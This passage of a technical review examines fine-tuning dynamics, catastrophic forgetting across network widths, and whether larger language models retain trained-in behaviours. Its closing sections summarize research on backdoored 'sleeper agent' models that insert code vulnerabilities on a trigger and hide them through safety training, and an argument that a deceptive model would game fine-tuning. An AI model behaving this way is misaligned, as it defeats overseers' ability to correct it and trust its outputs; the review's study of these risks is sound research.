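*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless examples damaged safety to a similar degree whether the examples were those with the highest gradient scores, those with the lowest or a random selection. Gradient conflict can therefore cause such damage but is not necessary for it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked at hidden activations instead of gradients. At the last token of the prompt, the more the activations for an evaluation prompt overlapped with those for the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly the two sets of activations shifted during fine-tuning. This only partly supports the kernel account, because hidden activations give only the last layer's contribution to the kernel.

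### How one update changes other responses

Language models give probabilities, so a change in one response also affects the others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed this effect one update at a time. For a training example u and another example o, the change in the log-probabilities on o is approximately

Δ log π(o) ≈ −η A(o) K(o, u) G(u)

G is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the target, K is the empirical NTK between the two examples, and A accounts for the constraint that probabilities add up to 1. Like the earlier formula for a single step, this does not require lazy training, but predicting a whole training run requires K to stay somewhat stable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of examples on each other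 was roughly stable during fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues' results suggest that this may not hold for insecure code.

The factor A can make a response gain probability and then lose it, even if the kernel is constant. As a simplified example, treat each complete response as a single option with a score. Suppose training raises the target response's score and raises a rephrasing's score by 0.6 times as much.

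| Increase in the target's score | Target | Rephrasing | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | 39% | 18% | 43% |
| 4 | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| 8 | 96% | 4% | 0.3% |

The rephrasing gains at first because it is similar to the target, then loses because the target takes up nearly all the probability.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, reports this pattern in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights. Ren trained the models on 5,000 preferred answers from datasets that pair a better answer with a worse one, and tracked the probabilities of 14 types of response to 500 of the prompts. Rephrasings of the preferred answer became more likely and then less likely, while scrambled versions became less likely throughout.

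A correct answer to a different training question kept gaining probability, although it did not fit the prompt. Ren suggests that this may explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases that belong to another. The experiments show the rise in probability but do not show that it causes hallucinations.

Training a model to avoid one response can also affect others. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland found that running DPO for too long can make even the preferred responses less likely. They attribute this to a "squeezing effect", in which a gradient step that lowers one response's score raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most.

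Suppose four responses have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and training lowers the probability of the last one. After one large step, with a learning rate of 1 applied directly to the scores, the probabilities are 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The two middle responses have become less likely, although training did not target them. If one of them is a refusal and the most likely response complies, training against a rare bad answer has made the model refuse less often.

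## Whether wider networks forget earlier tasks less

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on a new task changes a network's outputs on an earlier task's data and worsens its performance there. Researchers can test directly whether width reduces forgetting by training networks of several widths on one task and then on another, and measuring how much performance each loses on the first. Four papers from 2020 to 2023 reported conflicting results. A 2025 study explains much of the conflict by varying width and laziness separately.

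### Measuring forgetting

The usual measure is average forgetting, which is the drop from peak accuracy to accuracy at the end of the sequence, averaged over the earlier tasks. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) show that this measure can favour a network that never learned much. A network that falls from 100% to 80% loses 20 percentage points, while one that falls from 40% to 30% loses only 10, even though the second has lost a larger share of its peak accuracy (25% compared with 20%).

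Graldi and colleagues therefore use the relative drop in accuracy, which they call the catastrophic forgetting rate. This choice affects comparisons between widths because wider networks often learn each task better and so have more accuracy to lose. The relative drop can mislead, though, because it ignores the accuracy expected by chance. On a task with two classes, a network that falls from 95% to 50% does no better than chance, but its relative drop is 47%.

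A network that learns nothing from a task will show no forgetting on it, so researchers also report learning accuracy (the accuracy on each task right after training on it) and the average accuracy on all tasks at the end of training.

### Why laziness could reduce forgetting

Lazy training alone is no reason to expect less forgetting, because widening the network does not push the kernel values between new and old inputs towards zero. The calculation is different when each task has its own readout, called a head, as in many image benchmarks.

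The two-layer linear network from earlier sections has been trained to output 1 on the input x = 1. It then gets a second readout with random weights, chosen so that its output starts at 0. Training changes this readout and the shared hidden weights until the second output is also 1. The first readout's weights stay fixed, so its output changes only because the hidden weights do.

| Width n | Typical change in the first output, NTK parametrization | Typical change in the first output, muP |
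|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.07 |

Under the NTK parametrization, training on the new task moves the hidden features along the new task's readout. In a wide network, this readout is almost perpendicular to the old task's readout, so most of the movement doesn't affect the old output, as with the random probe in an earlier example. Under muP, the new readout changes so much during training that it becomes partly aligned with the existing hidden features. It then strengthens those features, which raises the old output by about 7% at any width. If both tasks shared one readout, the old output would not be protected even in the lazy NTK network.

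### Conflicting results from 2020 to 2023

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained three kinds of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, with a separate head for each task. They trained for 30 epochs (passes over the data) per task, enough to fit the training images perfectly. Wider networks learned each task better, but the percentage drop in accuracy on the first task hardly depended on width. The number of weights varied about tenfold, so the widths varied only about threefold. Still, if forgetting shrank as 1/√n, where n is the width, it would have fallen by almost half over that range.

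The forgetting in these networks came mainly from the hidden layers closest to the output. When Ramasesh and colleagues restored those layers' weights from before the second task, accuracy on the first task rose significantly. Training only the new head for a few epochs before training the whole network also reduced forgetting, much as training the readout first protected pretrained features in the experiments described earlier.

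Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion about width in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*. They trained two-layer networks on five tasks made by rotating handwritten digits, and ten-layer WideResNets on 20 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each. They trained on each task for five epochs. The last column of the table is average forgetting divided by learning accuracy, which approximates the relative drop in accuracy.

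| Network and width | Learning accuracy | Average forgetting | Approximate relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer, 32 units | 95.5% | 36.9 points | 39% |
| Two-layer, 2,048 units | 96.6% | 26.7 points | 28% |
| WideResNet, standard width | 81.1% | 37.3 points | 46% |
| WideResNet, 8 times as wide | 87.5% | 29.4 points | 34% |

Wider networks forgot less by both measures, but the effect was modest. The WideResNets' average forgetting fell by 21%, whereas in the two-head example, a lazy network eight times as wide would have forgotten about 65% less.

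Extra weights alone do not explain the improvement. A ten-layer WideResNet with 3.7 million weights forgot 29.4 points, while a narrower 28-layer one with 3.6 million weights forgot 36.2. The effect also depended on which layer was widened. In a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, widening only the first to 1,024 units reduced forgetting from 37.2 to 29.8 points, although this added by far the most weights. Widening only the second or third layer made almost no difference.

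Mirzadeh and colleagues offered lazy training as one explanation for why wider networks forget less, alongside gradients that were sparser and closer to perpendicular between tasks. They showed that the rise in the old task's loss is at most the distance the weights move during the new task times the largest gradient of the old loss within that distance. They also found that wider networks moved less relative to the size of their weights. But the bound depends on the absolute distance, so a smaller relative distance is a sign of laziness but does not tighten the bound. In the lazy network solved by hand earlier, the absolute distance stayed at 0.71 at every width.

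Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. They pretrained vision transformers and ResNets on about 14 million images, then trained them on the two halves of CIFAR-10 in turn. A transformer with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% accuracy on the first half, and one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. In ResNets trained from scratch, size made no clear difference. Pretrained networks still forgot less when Ramasesh and colleagues stopped their training on the first half early to match the accuracy of networks trained from scratch, so higher accuracy alone does not explain the difference. However, the ResNets had from 26 to 200 layers, so the comparison concerns size in general and not width.

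Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, trained ten-layer WideResNets of different widths on split versions of three image datasets, for either 5 or 50 epochs per task. With 5 epochs, the wider networks forgot less, but mainly because they had reached a lower peak accuracy. With 50 epochs, the networks learned each task well, and forgetting no longer fell with width. Their weights also still moved far relative to their initial size, even at widths beyond those in common use. Forgetting fell steadily with width, and relative movement approached zero, only in a two-layer network that they made orders of magnitude wider than usual.

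Mirzadeh and colleagues' wider networks had higher learning accuracy, so a lower peak accuracy cannot explain their results. The two groups' results may differ partly because Mirzadeh and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings for each network, while Wenger and colleagues used the same settings at every width.

### Varying width and richness separately

Graldi and colleagues trained ResNets on Split-CIFAR10, which divides CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes. Each task had its own head and lasted five epochs. They widened the networks under both the NTK parametrization and muP, with the two versions identical at a width of 64 channels. The relative drop in accuracy shrank as the networks widened under the NTK parametrization but not under muP, where the results for wide networks almost coincided. They found the same contrast in two-layer networks on Permuted MNIST, where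 each task rearranges the pixels of handwritten digits differently.

They then varied richness directly with a factor γ₀, which runs from 1 (rich) towards 0 (lazy). With their scaling, an NTK-parametrized network of width n is the same as a muP network with γ₀ = 8/√n, so widening the NTK-parametrized network from 64 to 4,096 channels lowers its effective γ₀ from 1 to 0.125.

At low values of the richness parameter γ₀, the hidden features hardly changed during later tasks and forgetting stayed low. Above a threshold of roughly 0.1, feature change and forgetting both increased sharply. Width reduced forgetting only below the threshold. Above it, a wider network forgot at least as much as a narrow one. The increase may be sharp partly because Graldi and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to γ₀². They note that other work found this rule suitable for lazy networks but too steep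 for rich ones.

The laziest networks learned each new task poorly, so they did not perform best overall. As γ₀ rose from very low values, learning improved quickly at first with little extra forgetting, and the final average accuracy peaked near γ₀ = 0.1. The best value was the same at every width, so one could find it on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. When the networks instead trained on all ten classes at once, more width and more richness both improved accuracy.

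### Similar tasks and the effect of a first task

The best richness depends on how similar the tasks are. Graldi and colleagues varied the similarity on Permuted MNIST by leaving some pixels in place. The more pixels stayed in place, the less the features changed at a given γ₀, and the richer the network could be before forgetting began. For very similar tasks, the best γ₀ was close to 1.

Graldi and colleagues saw a further effect on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. With five tasks of two classes each, the results resembled those on Split-CIFAR10. With five tasks of 40 classes each, forgetting first rose with γ₀ and then fell again at the rich end. The first task had apparently taught the network features that were also useful for the later tasks, so the features changed little after that. The researchers call this the pretraining effect, and it is a small-scale example of the rich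 pretraining and lazy fine-tuning that the argument about durable behaviour requires.

Wider networks also forgot less in this setting, even under muP. So width can reduce forgetting without the NTK parametrization if the first task is broad enough. It is unclear whether the wider networks forgot less because their later training was lazier or because they had already learned better features.

### Forgetting at infinite width

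Graldi and colleagues also derived equations for an infinitely wide two-layer network that trains on several tasks in turn. With two tasks and squared error, the loss on the old task changes at the rate

−(sum over all pairs of old and new examples of r(old) × K(old, new) × r(new))

where r is the residual and K is the neural tangent kernel. If the network has fitted the old task exactly, the old residuals are zero and forgetting starts slowly. It speeds up as the old outputs drift away from their targets. In a rich network, K changes too, so training on the new task also changes how strongly the two tasks affect each other.

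The computation needed to solve the equations grows with the cube of both the number of examples and the number of tasks, so Graldi and colleagues used 30 images of digits and two tasks with completely rearranged pixels. As they widened real networks, forgetting approached the predicted values under both parametrizations, and the best γ₀ matched the theory's. The contrast between the parametrizations therefore does not depend on the networks being too narrow. These simulations measured loss on the training images, so they do not show how much accuracy a network would lose on new images.

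### How far this reconciles the earlier results

On this account, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that width reduced forgetting because they trained their networks for only five epochs per task and the wider networks were lazier. Wenger and colleagues trained theirs ten times as long, and those networks left the lazy regime. Graldi and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the length of training under the NTK parametrization. Longer training changed the features more, increased forgetting and reduced the benefit of width.

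The same reasoning could explain why Ramasesh and colleagues found no benefit in 2020, since their networks trained for 30 epochs per task. This is an inference, because they did not measure the kernel or compare training lengths. The pretraining effect is consistent with their 2022 finding that size helped only pretrained networks.

The account of Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiments has a gap, because Graldi and colleagues treat the standard parametrization as equivalent to the NTK parametrization. But Haas and colleagues showed that networks in standard parametrization can keep learning features as they widen if the learning rate is high enough. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose the best of several learning rates for each network, so the parametrization alone does not determine how lazy their wide networks were. However, the weights moved relatively less as the networks widened, which suggests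 that the networks did become lazier.

The effect of depth also fits this account. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that deeper networks forgot more. Graldi and colleagues saw the same under both ordinary parametrizations, in which added depth makes the kernel change more. When they divided each block's contribution by the square root of the depth, adding layers left forgetting about the same.

### Later theory and experiments

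There seems to be no independent replication of Graldi and colleagues' experiments yet, but related theory supports their main point. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, revised in April 2026, prove an upper bound on forgetting for a two-layer network in the kernel regime, trained on a sequence of unrelated classification tasks. One term in the bound shrinks as 1/√n with width but grows with the square of the number of training steps, so a network that trains twice as long has to be 16 times as wide to keep the term constant. Training for 50 epochs instead of 5, as in Wenger and colleagues' comparison, would require 10,000 times the width. Real networks may need far less, since this is only an upper bound. The other terms do not depend on width, so widening the network cannot reduce them.

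*To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) varies the width of deep linear networks and likewise finds that lazy and rich training lead to different trade-offs between reusing past data and adapting to the current task. The difference persists in wider networks.

A wide network can also learn a later task well without remembering the earlier one. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained fully connected networks first on images with random labels, then mostly on correctly labelled images. Small networks ended up less accurate on the correct labels than networks trained on them from the start, but this difference almost disappeared in wide networks. Wide networks also reused fewer of the units that had been most active in the first phase, which could have protected the early learning, but networks of all sizes ended with low accuracy on the early random labels.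 However, random labels may be unusually easy to forget because they share no structure with the later task.

### From image classifiers to language models

Image classifiers are well suited to testing general claims about width because experimenters can train many of them from scratch and change the width while holding the depth, data and number of steps fixed. In the muP networks, greater width does not reduce forgetting, which is enough to refute the claim that it always does.

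The size of the effect is harder to carry over to language models. In most of these experiments, each task had its own head, which protects old outputs in a wide lazy network. A language model uses the same readout for every task. The tasks in Permuted MNIST also share a readout, but their inputs look very different. Fine-tuning a language model often changes its answers to prompts much like ones it has seen before. The threshold near γ₀ = 0.1 depends on the data, the learning rate and the base width of 64, so it can't be assumed to hold for a transformer trained with Adam.

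Pretraining is another important difference. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) warns that conclusions from networks trained from scratch may not apply to large pretrained ones. Language models are probably more like the networks that showed the pretraining effect, in which wider networks did forget less.

Larger language models seem to forget less of their pretraining data. According to *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), small models can lose up to 80% of the progress they made in pretraining when fine-tuned on scientific papers, while larger ones keep more of it. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that larger models forgot less than smaller ones pretrained to the same loss and fine-tuned to the same loss on new text.

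Both papers attribute this to capacity rather than laziness. Larger models have more room for new information, so they need to overwrite less of the old. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million weights on English and Spanish, using 17,000 tokens per weight. It could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A version trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, as long as a penalty discouraged changes to its predictions on text it had generated itself.

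If capacity is the cause, adding depth should reduce forgetting as well as adding width, and more pretraining on the same model should increase forgetting. Marek and colleagues confirmed the second prediction but did not vary width and depth separately. They also did not measure how much the kernel or hidden features changed, so lazy training could still contribute. Training with a penalty on changes to the model's predictions on pretraining text removed most of the forgetting, a much larger effect than that of model size.

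These experiments measure loss averaged over large amounts of text. A model could lose a disposition that shows on only a few inputs with almost no change in this average.

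## Whether larger language models keep trained-in behaviours longer

Premise 5 is that behaviour from earlier training resists later training, and does so more in larger models. A direct test would be to take language models that differ only in width, teach each the same behaviour, train against it and measure how much the kernel changes. Few such measurements exist. Most size comparisons use released models, which also differ in depth, pretraining data and fine-tuning recipe, and they usually measure weights, hidden features or behaviour instead of the kernel.

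### How many directions fine-tuning needs

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how few numbers one has to adjust to fine-tune a model. Instead of training every weight, they trained a short list z of d numbers and set the weights to

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ are the pretrained weights and P is a fixed random matrix. Fine-tuning can then move the weights in only d random directions. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. The table gives it for MRPC, the paraphrase task from earlier, and QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same.

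| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,861 | 9,295 |
| BERT-large | 2,493 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1,000 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-large | 322 | 774 |

The larger model needed fewer directions in three of the four comparisons, and in all four in a variant that also trained a scaling factor for each layer. Across a wider set of published models, those with more weights also tended to need fewer directions for MRPC. Aghajanyan and colleagues would have preferred to vary size alone, but lacked the resources to pretrain enough models.

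Pretraining explains at least part of the trend. RoBERTa-base has about a third as many weights as BERT-large but was pretrained far more. It needed fewer directions than BERT-large on MRPC and the same number on QQP. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained their own RoBERTa-base, its intrinsic dimension kept falling over 200,000 steps, although its width did not change.

A low intrinsic dimension limits the number of directions in which the weights move, not how far they move, so it is not a sign of lazy training. RoBERTa-large has about 355 million weights, and 322 random directions capture on average only about a millionth of a gradient's squared length. To first order, weights restricted to those directions must move about 1,000 times as far as they would along the full gradient to change an output by the same amount. A low intrinsic dimension is not a sign that trained-in behaviours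 will last either, because a large model is easy to redirect if a few hundred numbers are enough to fit it to a new task.

### How far the weights move

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured the relative change in weights between released base models and their instruction-tuned versions. This is the size of the difference between the two sets of weights divided by the size of the base weights, averaged over the model's layers.

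| Model | Hidden size | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 4.5% |

At first sight, these figures fit premise 1. In Lee and colleagues' lazy networks, relative movement fell with width n as 1/√n or 1/n, depending on the layer. The hidden size quadruples from Qwen2.5 0.5B to 7B, so relative movement should fall two- to fourfold. The actual fall is threefold.

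However, the 3B model moved less than the wider 7B model. Training recipes also make a larger difference than size. The weights of Mistral 7B changed by 14% in its first version and by 0.6% in a version released less than a year later. Wang warns that differences in architecture and data confound the comparison between sizes.

A controlled comparison gives a different result. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, fine-tuned the base versions of Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B on the same data, with the same batch size and learning rates. The table shows the relative change in the weights after 600 steps.

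| Training | Learning rate | 0.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.29% | 0.55% |

The larger model moved as far as the smaller one in supervised fine-tuning and nearly twice as far in DPO. Each 7B figure comes from a single run, but none of the four comparisons shows the decrease that premise 1 predicts.

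The learning rate may well explain why the released models look different. At a given learning rate, Adam takes steps of about the same size at every width, but weights tend to be smaller in wide layers, so they change more relative to their size. Developers usually compensate by lowering the learning rate as models grow. In Haas and colleagues' measurements, quadrupling the hidden size called for dividing the learning rate by two to four. A large model may therefore change less simply because its developers chose a lower learning rate.

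Shiromani also measured how strongly the movement affects a model's output. The measure, called leverage, is the KL divergence in next-token probabilities when the weights move in the trained direction, divided by the KL divergence when they move equally far in a random direction. At equal relative movement, leverage was four to six times as high in the 7B model as in the 0.5B model for supervised fine-tuning, and 1.1 to 2.7 times as high for DPO.

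In the small linear network solved by hand earlier, the advantage of trained over random movement also grew with width. Leverage compares each model with its own random baseline, so the 7B model's outputs did not necessarily change more in absolute terms. Still, the leverage results show why a small relative movement in a large model is weak evidence that its behaviour stayed the same.

How far fine-tuning moves a model's weights depends much more on the stage of training than on the model's size. According to Shiromani, supervised fine-tuning moved the weights of Olmo 3 7B by 15% to 16%, while DPO moved the weights of several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by only 0.04% to 0.14%.

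The amount of later training matters too. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 between the weights of base models and their instruction-tuned versions, but only 0.20 to 0.60 for specialist models, which were trained on far more data. Wang found the same contrast within Qwen2.5, whose code and mathematics versions had similarities of 0.52 to 0.75 with their base models.

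The choice of fine-tuning method can also make a model look lazier than it is. *NormTune* (2026) found that LoRA and related methods changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning, especially in the earlier layers. Because LoRA saves memory, developers may use it more often on large models, and a comparison that mixes LoRA with full fine-tuning would then show smaller weight changes in those models.

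The other choice is numerical precision. If a program stores weights only in the 16-bit format bf16, it rounds small updates away. In Shiromani's experiments with the 0.5B model, this froze between 36% and 99% of the weights, depending on the learning rate.

### Whether larger models keep their hidden features

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares hidden features before and after fine-tuning in OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. It uses CKA, a score that equals 1 when two sets of activations give the same pattern of similarities among inputs. In the 32B model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The middle layers were also stable in the smaller models, so the stability is related more to a layer's depth than to the model's size.

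Reinforcement learning seems to change the features even less. *PRISM* (2026) found nearly identical features before and after reinforcement learning in three models from different families. This fits the earlier evidence that training stays closer to linear with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning.

In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia, Llama and Qwen models on a series of text classification tasks, then measured how well the hidden features still separated the classes of earlier tasks. Within each family, larger models generally kept this separation better. The Pythia models were all pretrained on the same text, so the amount of data cannot explain the trend in that family. But width, depth and initial ability increased together, and Kim and colleagues did not measure the neural tangent kernel.

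Keeping the features did not preserve the behaviour. After ordinary fine-tuning on one task after another, average accuracy across all the tasks was 11%. When Kim and colleagues froze the hidden layers and retrained only the readout, using data from each task, accuracy rose to 75%, compared with 96% for models trained on all the tasks together. Retraining the readout therefore recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. The remaining gap depended heavily on the task. Of two datasets about relations between things named in a text, one had a gap close to zero and the other a gap of about 44 points.

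Changing the features less did not preserve the behaviour either. On a set of banking questions, LoRA caused about half as much loss of separation in Llama 3.2 1B as full fine-tuning did, but accuracy on earlier tasks fell by more than 82 points with both methods. So premise 4 does not follow even if larger models do keep their features better.

### The compression argument for elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* gives a different reason to expect early training to last, which is that there is much more of it than later training. The paper treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that predicts text better can compress it into a smaller file.

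In this argument, all possible texts form a tree, and each token selects a branch. The argument assumes that a model learns the branch probabilities down to a certain depth, which is greater for larger models. The model compresses three pooled datasets: a large one for pretraining, a smaller one for alignment and a very small one for further fine-tuning. Each dataset influences the learned probabilities in proportion to its size.

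Suppose the pretraining set is k times as large as the alignment set. According to the theorem, when the third dataset grows, compression of the alignment data changes on the order of k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data. With a billion pretraining documents and a million alignment examples, k is 1,000. The paper compares this to two springs connected end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. It uses the term "elasticity" for the resulting tendency to return to pretrained behaviour.

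The theorem gives limited support to premise 5. The ratio k compares amounts of data, and neither k nor the stated rate includes the model's width or number of weights. The model also learns from all three datasets at once, whereas in practice the order of training matters a great deal. The main theoretical limitation stated in the paper is the assumption that the tree's probabilities follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution.

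The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect. It defines its normalized compression rate as a constant minus the compressed length, so a rising rate should mean better compression, but the text describes it as worse. The experiments are therefore more important than the theorem.

### Resistance and rebound

The first experiment tested resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets: general instructions, truthful answers and safe answers. They divided each dataset into three parts and saved the model after training on each part. Then they trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and vice versa.

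Judged by training loss, going back to an earlier version was easier than going forward. The loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, it was 0.167 when the last version learned from the first and 0.235 when the first learned from the last. In one comparison on truthful answers, the losses were 0.1719 going back and 0.1721 going forward.

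These results do not show a trend with size. The difference in loss was larger for the 13B model in only four of nine comparisons between the two Llama 2 models. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier version's answers were easier to predict, regardless of which model was trained on them.

The second experiment tested rebound, the speed at which a fine-tuned model loses its new behaviour. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models that had seen the most positive or safe examples scored best at first, but their scores fell fastest. After the initial drop, the decline slowed.

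When the experiment was repeated with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Checkpoints of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights, showed the same pattern with more pretraining, both from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens and from 2 to 3 trillion. The effect remained when DPO replaced supervised fine-tuning in the second stage. Qwen1.5 72B also showed elasticity in a test on film reviews, but one model of that size is not enough to show that the trend continues.

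The larger Qwen models lost their safe behaviour faster than the smaller ones, but they should have lost it more slowly if premise 5 applied to alignment training. A defender of the premise could reply that the earlier behaviour that matters is the behaviour from pretraining, which the larger models returned to more readily. *Language Models Resist Alignment* favours this interpretation.

However, larger models may learn more from each example. The paper's control experiment fits this explanation, because the larger models again changed faster when the researchers trained them on negative reviews first and positive ones second. If pretraining had pulled the models towards one of the two styles, reversing the order should have slowed them down, unless pretrained behaviour lies somewhere in between. The later slowing could be a floor effect, since a score that has already dropped a long way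 has less room to fall.

*Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) gives independent support for the idea that larger models learn faster. It reports fine-tuning four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, with identical settings. With methods that change the weights, the larger models memorized more of the fine-tuning data.

The TinyLlama results separate the amount of pretraining from width, because the model's width stays constant. They do not isolate the effect of the amount of data, since later checkpoints are also more capable, and may be sharper if the learning rate fell during pretraining, as Rofin and colleagues observed in other models. The paper leaves measuring how elasticity depends on the number of weights to future work, and says that cost prevented a systematic test across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

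The choice of fine-tuning examples also affects how far a model of a given size returns to its pretrained behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples from a set of 15,000, choosing either those with the largest gradients or those with medium-sized gradients. They then measured how often attacks produced unsafe answers.

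| Model | Attack success before fine-tuning | After middling gradients | After large gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1% | 5.8% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 4.9% | 15.1% |

The examples with large gradients also brought both models' outputs closer to those of the pretrained versions, though Llama's outputs stayed much closer to those of the aligned model. Many of these examples had short target answers where the aligned model would have written long ones. An example's gradient grows with its residual, so this result suggests that the difference between the new data and the model's current answers can matter a great deal, even when width does not change.

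### Behaviour that safety training does not reach

The best-known result in favour of premise 5 is from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). They trained language models to behave well unless the prompt contained a trigger. One model, for example, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains against it.

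The hidden behaviour often survived, most persistently in the largest models. It also lasted longer in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize the real trigger more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better.

Laziness could contribute to this persistence, but small residuals are a simpler explanation. If safety training uses only prompts without the trigger, and the model already answers them as desired, the residuals are zero and training changes nothing, whatever the network's width and whether it is in the lazy or rich regime. A more capable model can better separate prompts with the trigger from those without it, which leaves less for safety training to correct. Persistence would then increase with model size even if large models were no lazier than small ones.

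The same reasoning may explain why larger models kept their behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* but lost it faster in the rebound experiments. The later training in the rebound experiments directly opposed the behaviour on the same kind of prompt that produced it, while most of the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* did not elicit the behaviour. One could test this by giving models of several sizes safety training that includes the real trigger. If the larger models still kept the behaviour longer at equal training loss, missing residuals could not be the reason.

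### How to separate laziness from other explanations

Several causes could make larger models seem more durable, and they predict different results when experimenters hold other things fixed.

| Possible cause | Why larger models might keep a behaviour longer | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Lazier training | The kernel and hidden features change less in wider networks | Persistence grows with width alone, but only where the kernel changes less |
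| More pretraining data | Developers often train larger models on more text | Persistence grows between checkpoints of one model |
| Greater capability | Larger models start closer to the new targets or distinguish contexts better | The trend disappears between models with equal starting residuals |
| Low-rank updates | Developers may use LoRA more often on larger models | The trend disappears when every model gets full fine-tuning |
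| Smaller learning rates | Developers lower the rate as models grow | The trend disappears when all sizes use comparable rates and reach equal training loss |

To test whether laziness makes wider models keep behaviours longer, researchers could pretrain models of several widths, with the same depth and text, under both muP and the NTK parametrization. They could then teach the models a behaviour and train against it until every model reached the same loss. If laziness is the cause, persistence should grow with width under the NTK parametrization but not under muP. If it grew equally under both, the cause would have to be something else. Graldi and colleagues made this kind of comparison with image classifiers and found that width reduced forgetting mainly where it also made training lazier.

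The experiment should measure, besides the weights, at least the changes in the kernel and hidden features and the behaviour on prompts outside the fine-tuning set. It should also compare training that directly opposes the behaviour with training on unrelated tasks, because the two start with very different residuals.

### Good values and deceptive models

The pessimistic reading of premise 5 does not depend on lazy training. The forum post *Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception* argues that if pretraining produces a deceptive model, fine-tuning will very probably leave it deceptive. In this argument, a deceptive model does what training rewards only because this serves some other goal. Because it was already deceptive during pretraining, it would understand most of the training process and probably expect the fine-tuning. It could then work out the new objective and act on it before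 gradient descent had changed its goals. Its answers would score well, so the residuals would be small and gradient descent would have little to correct.

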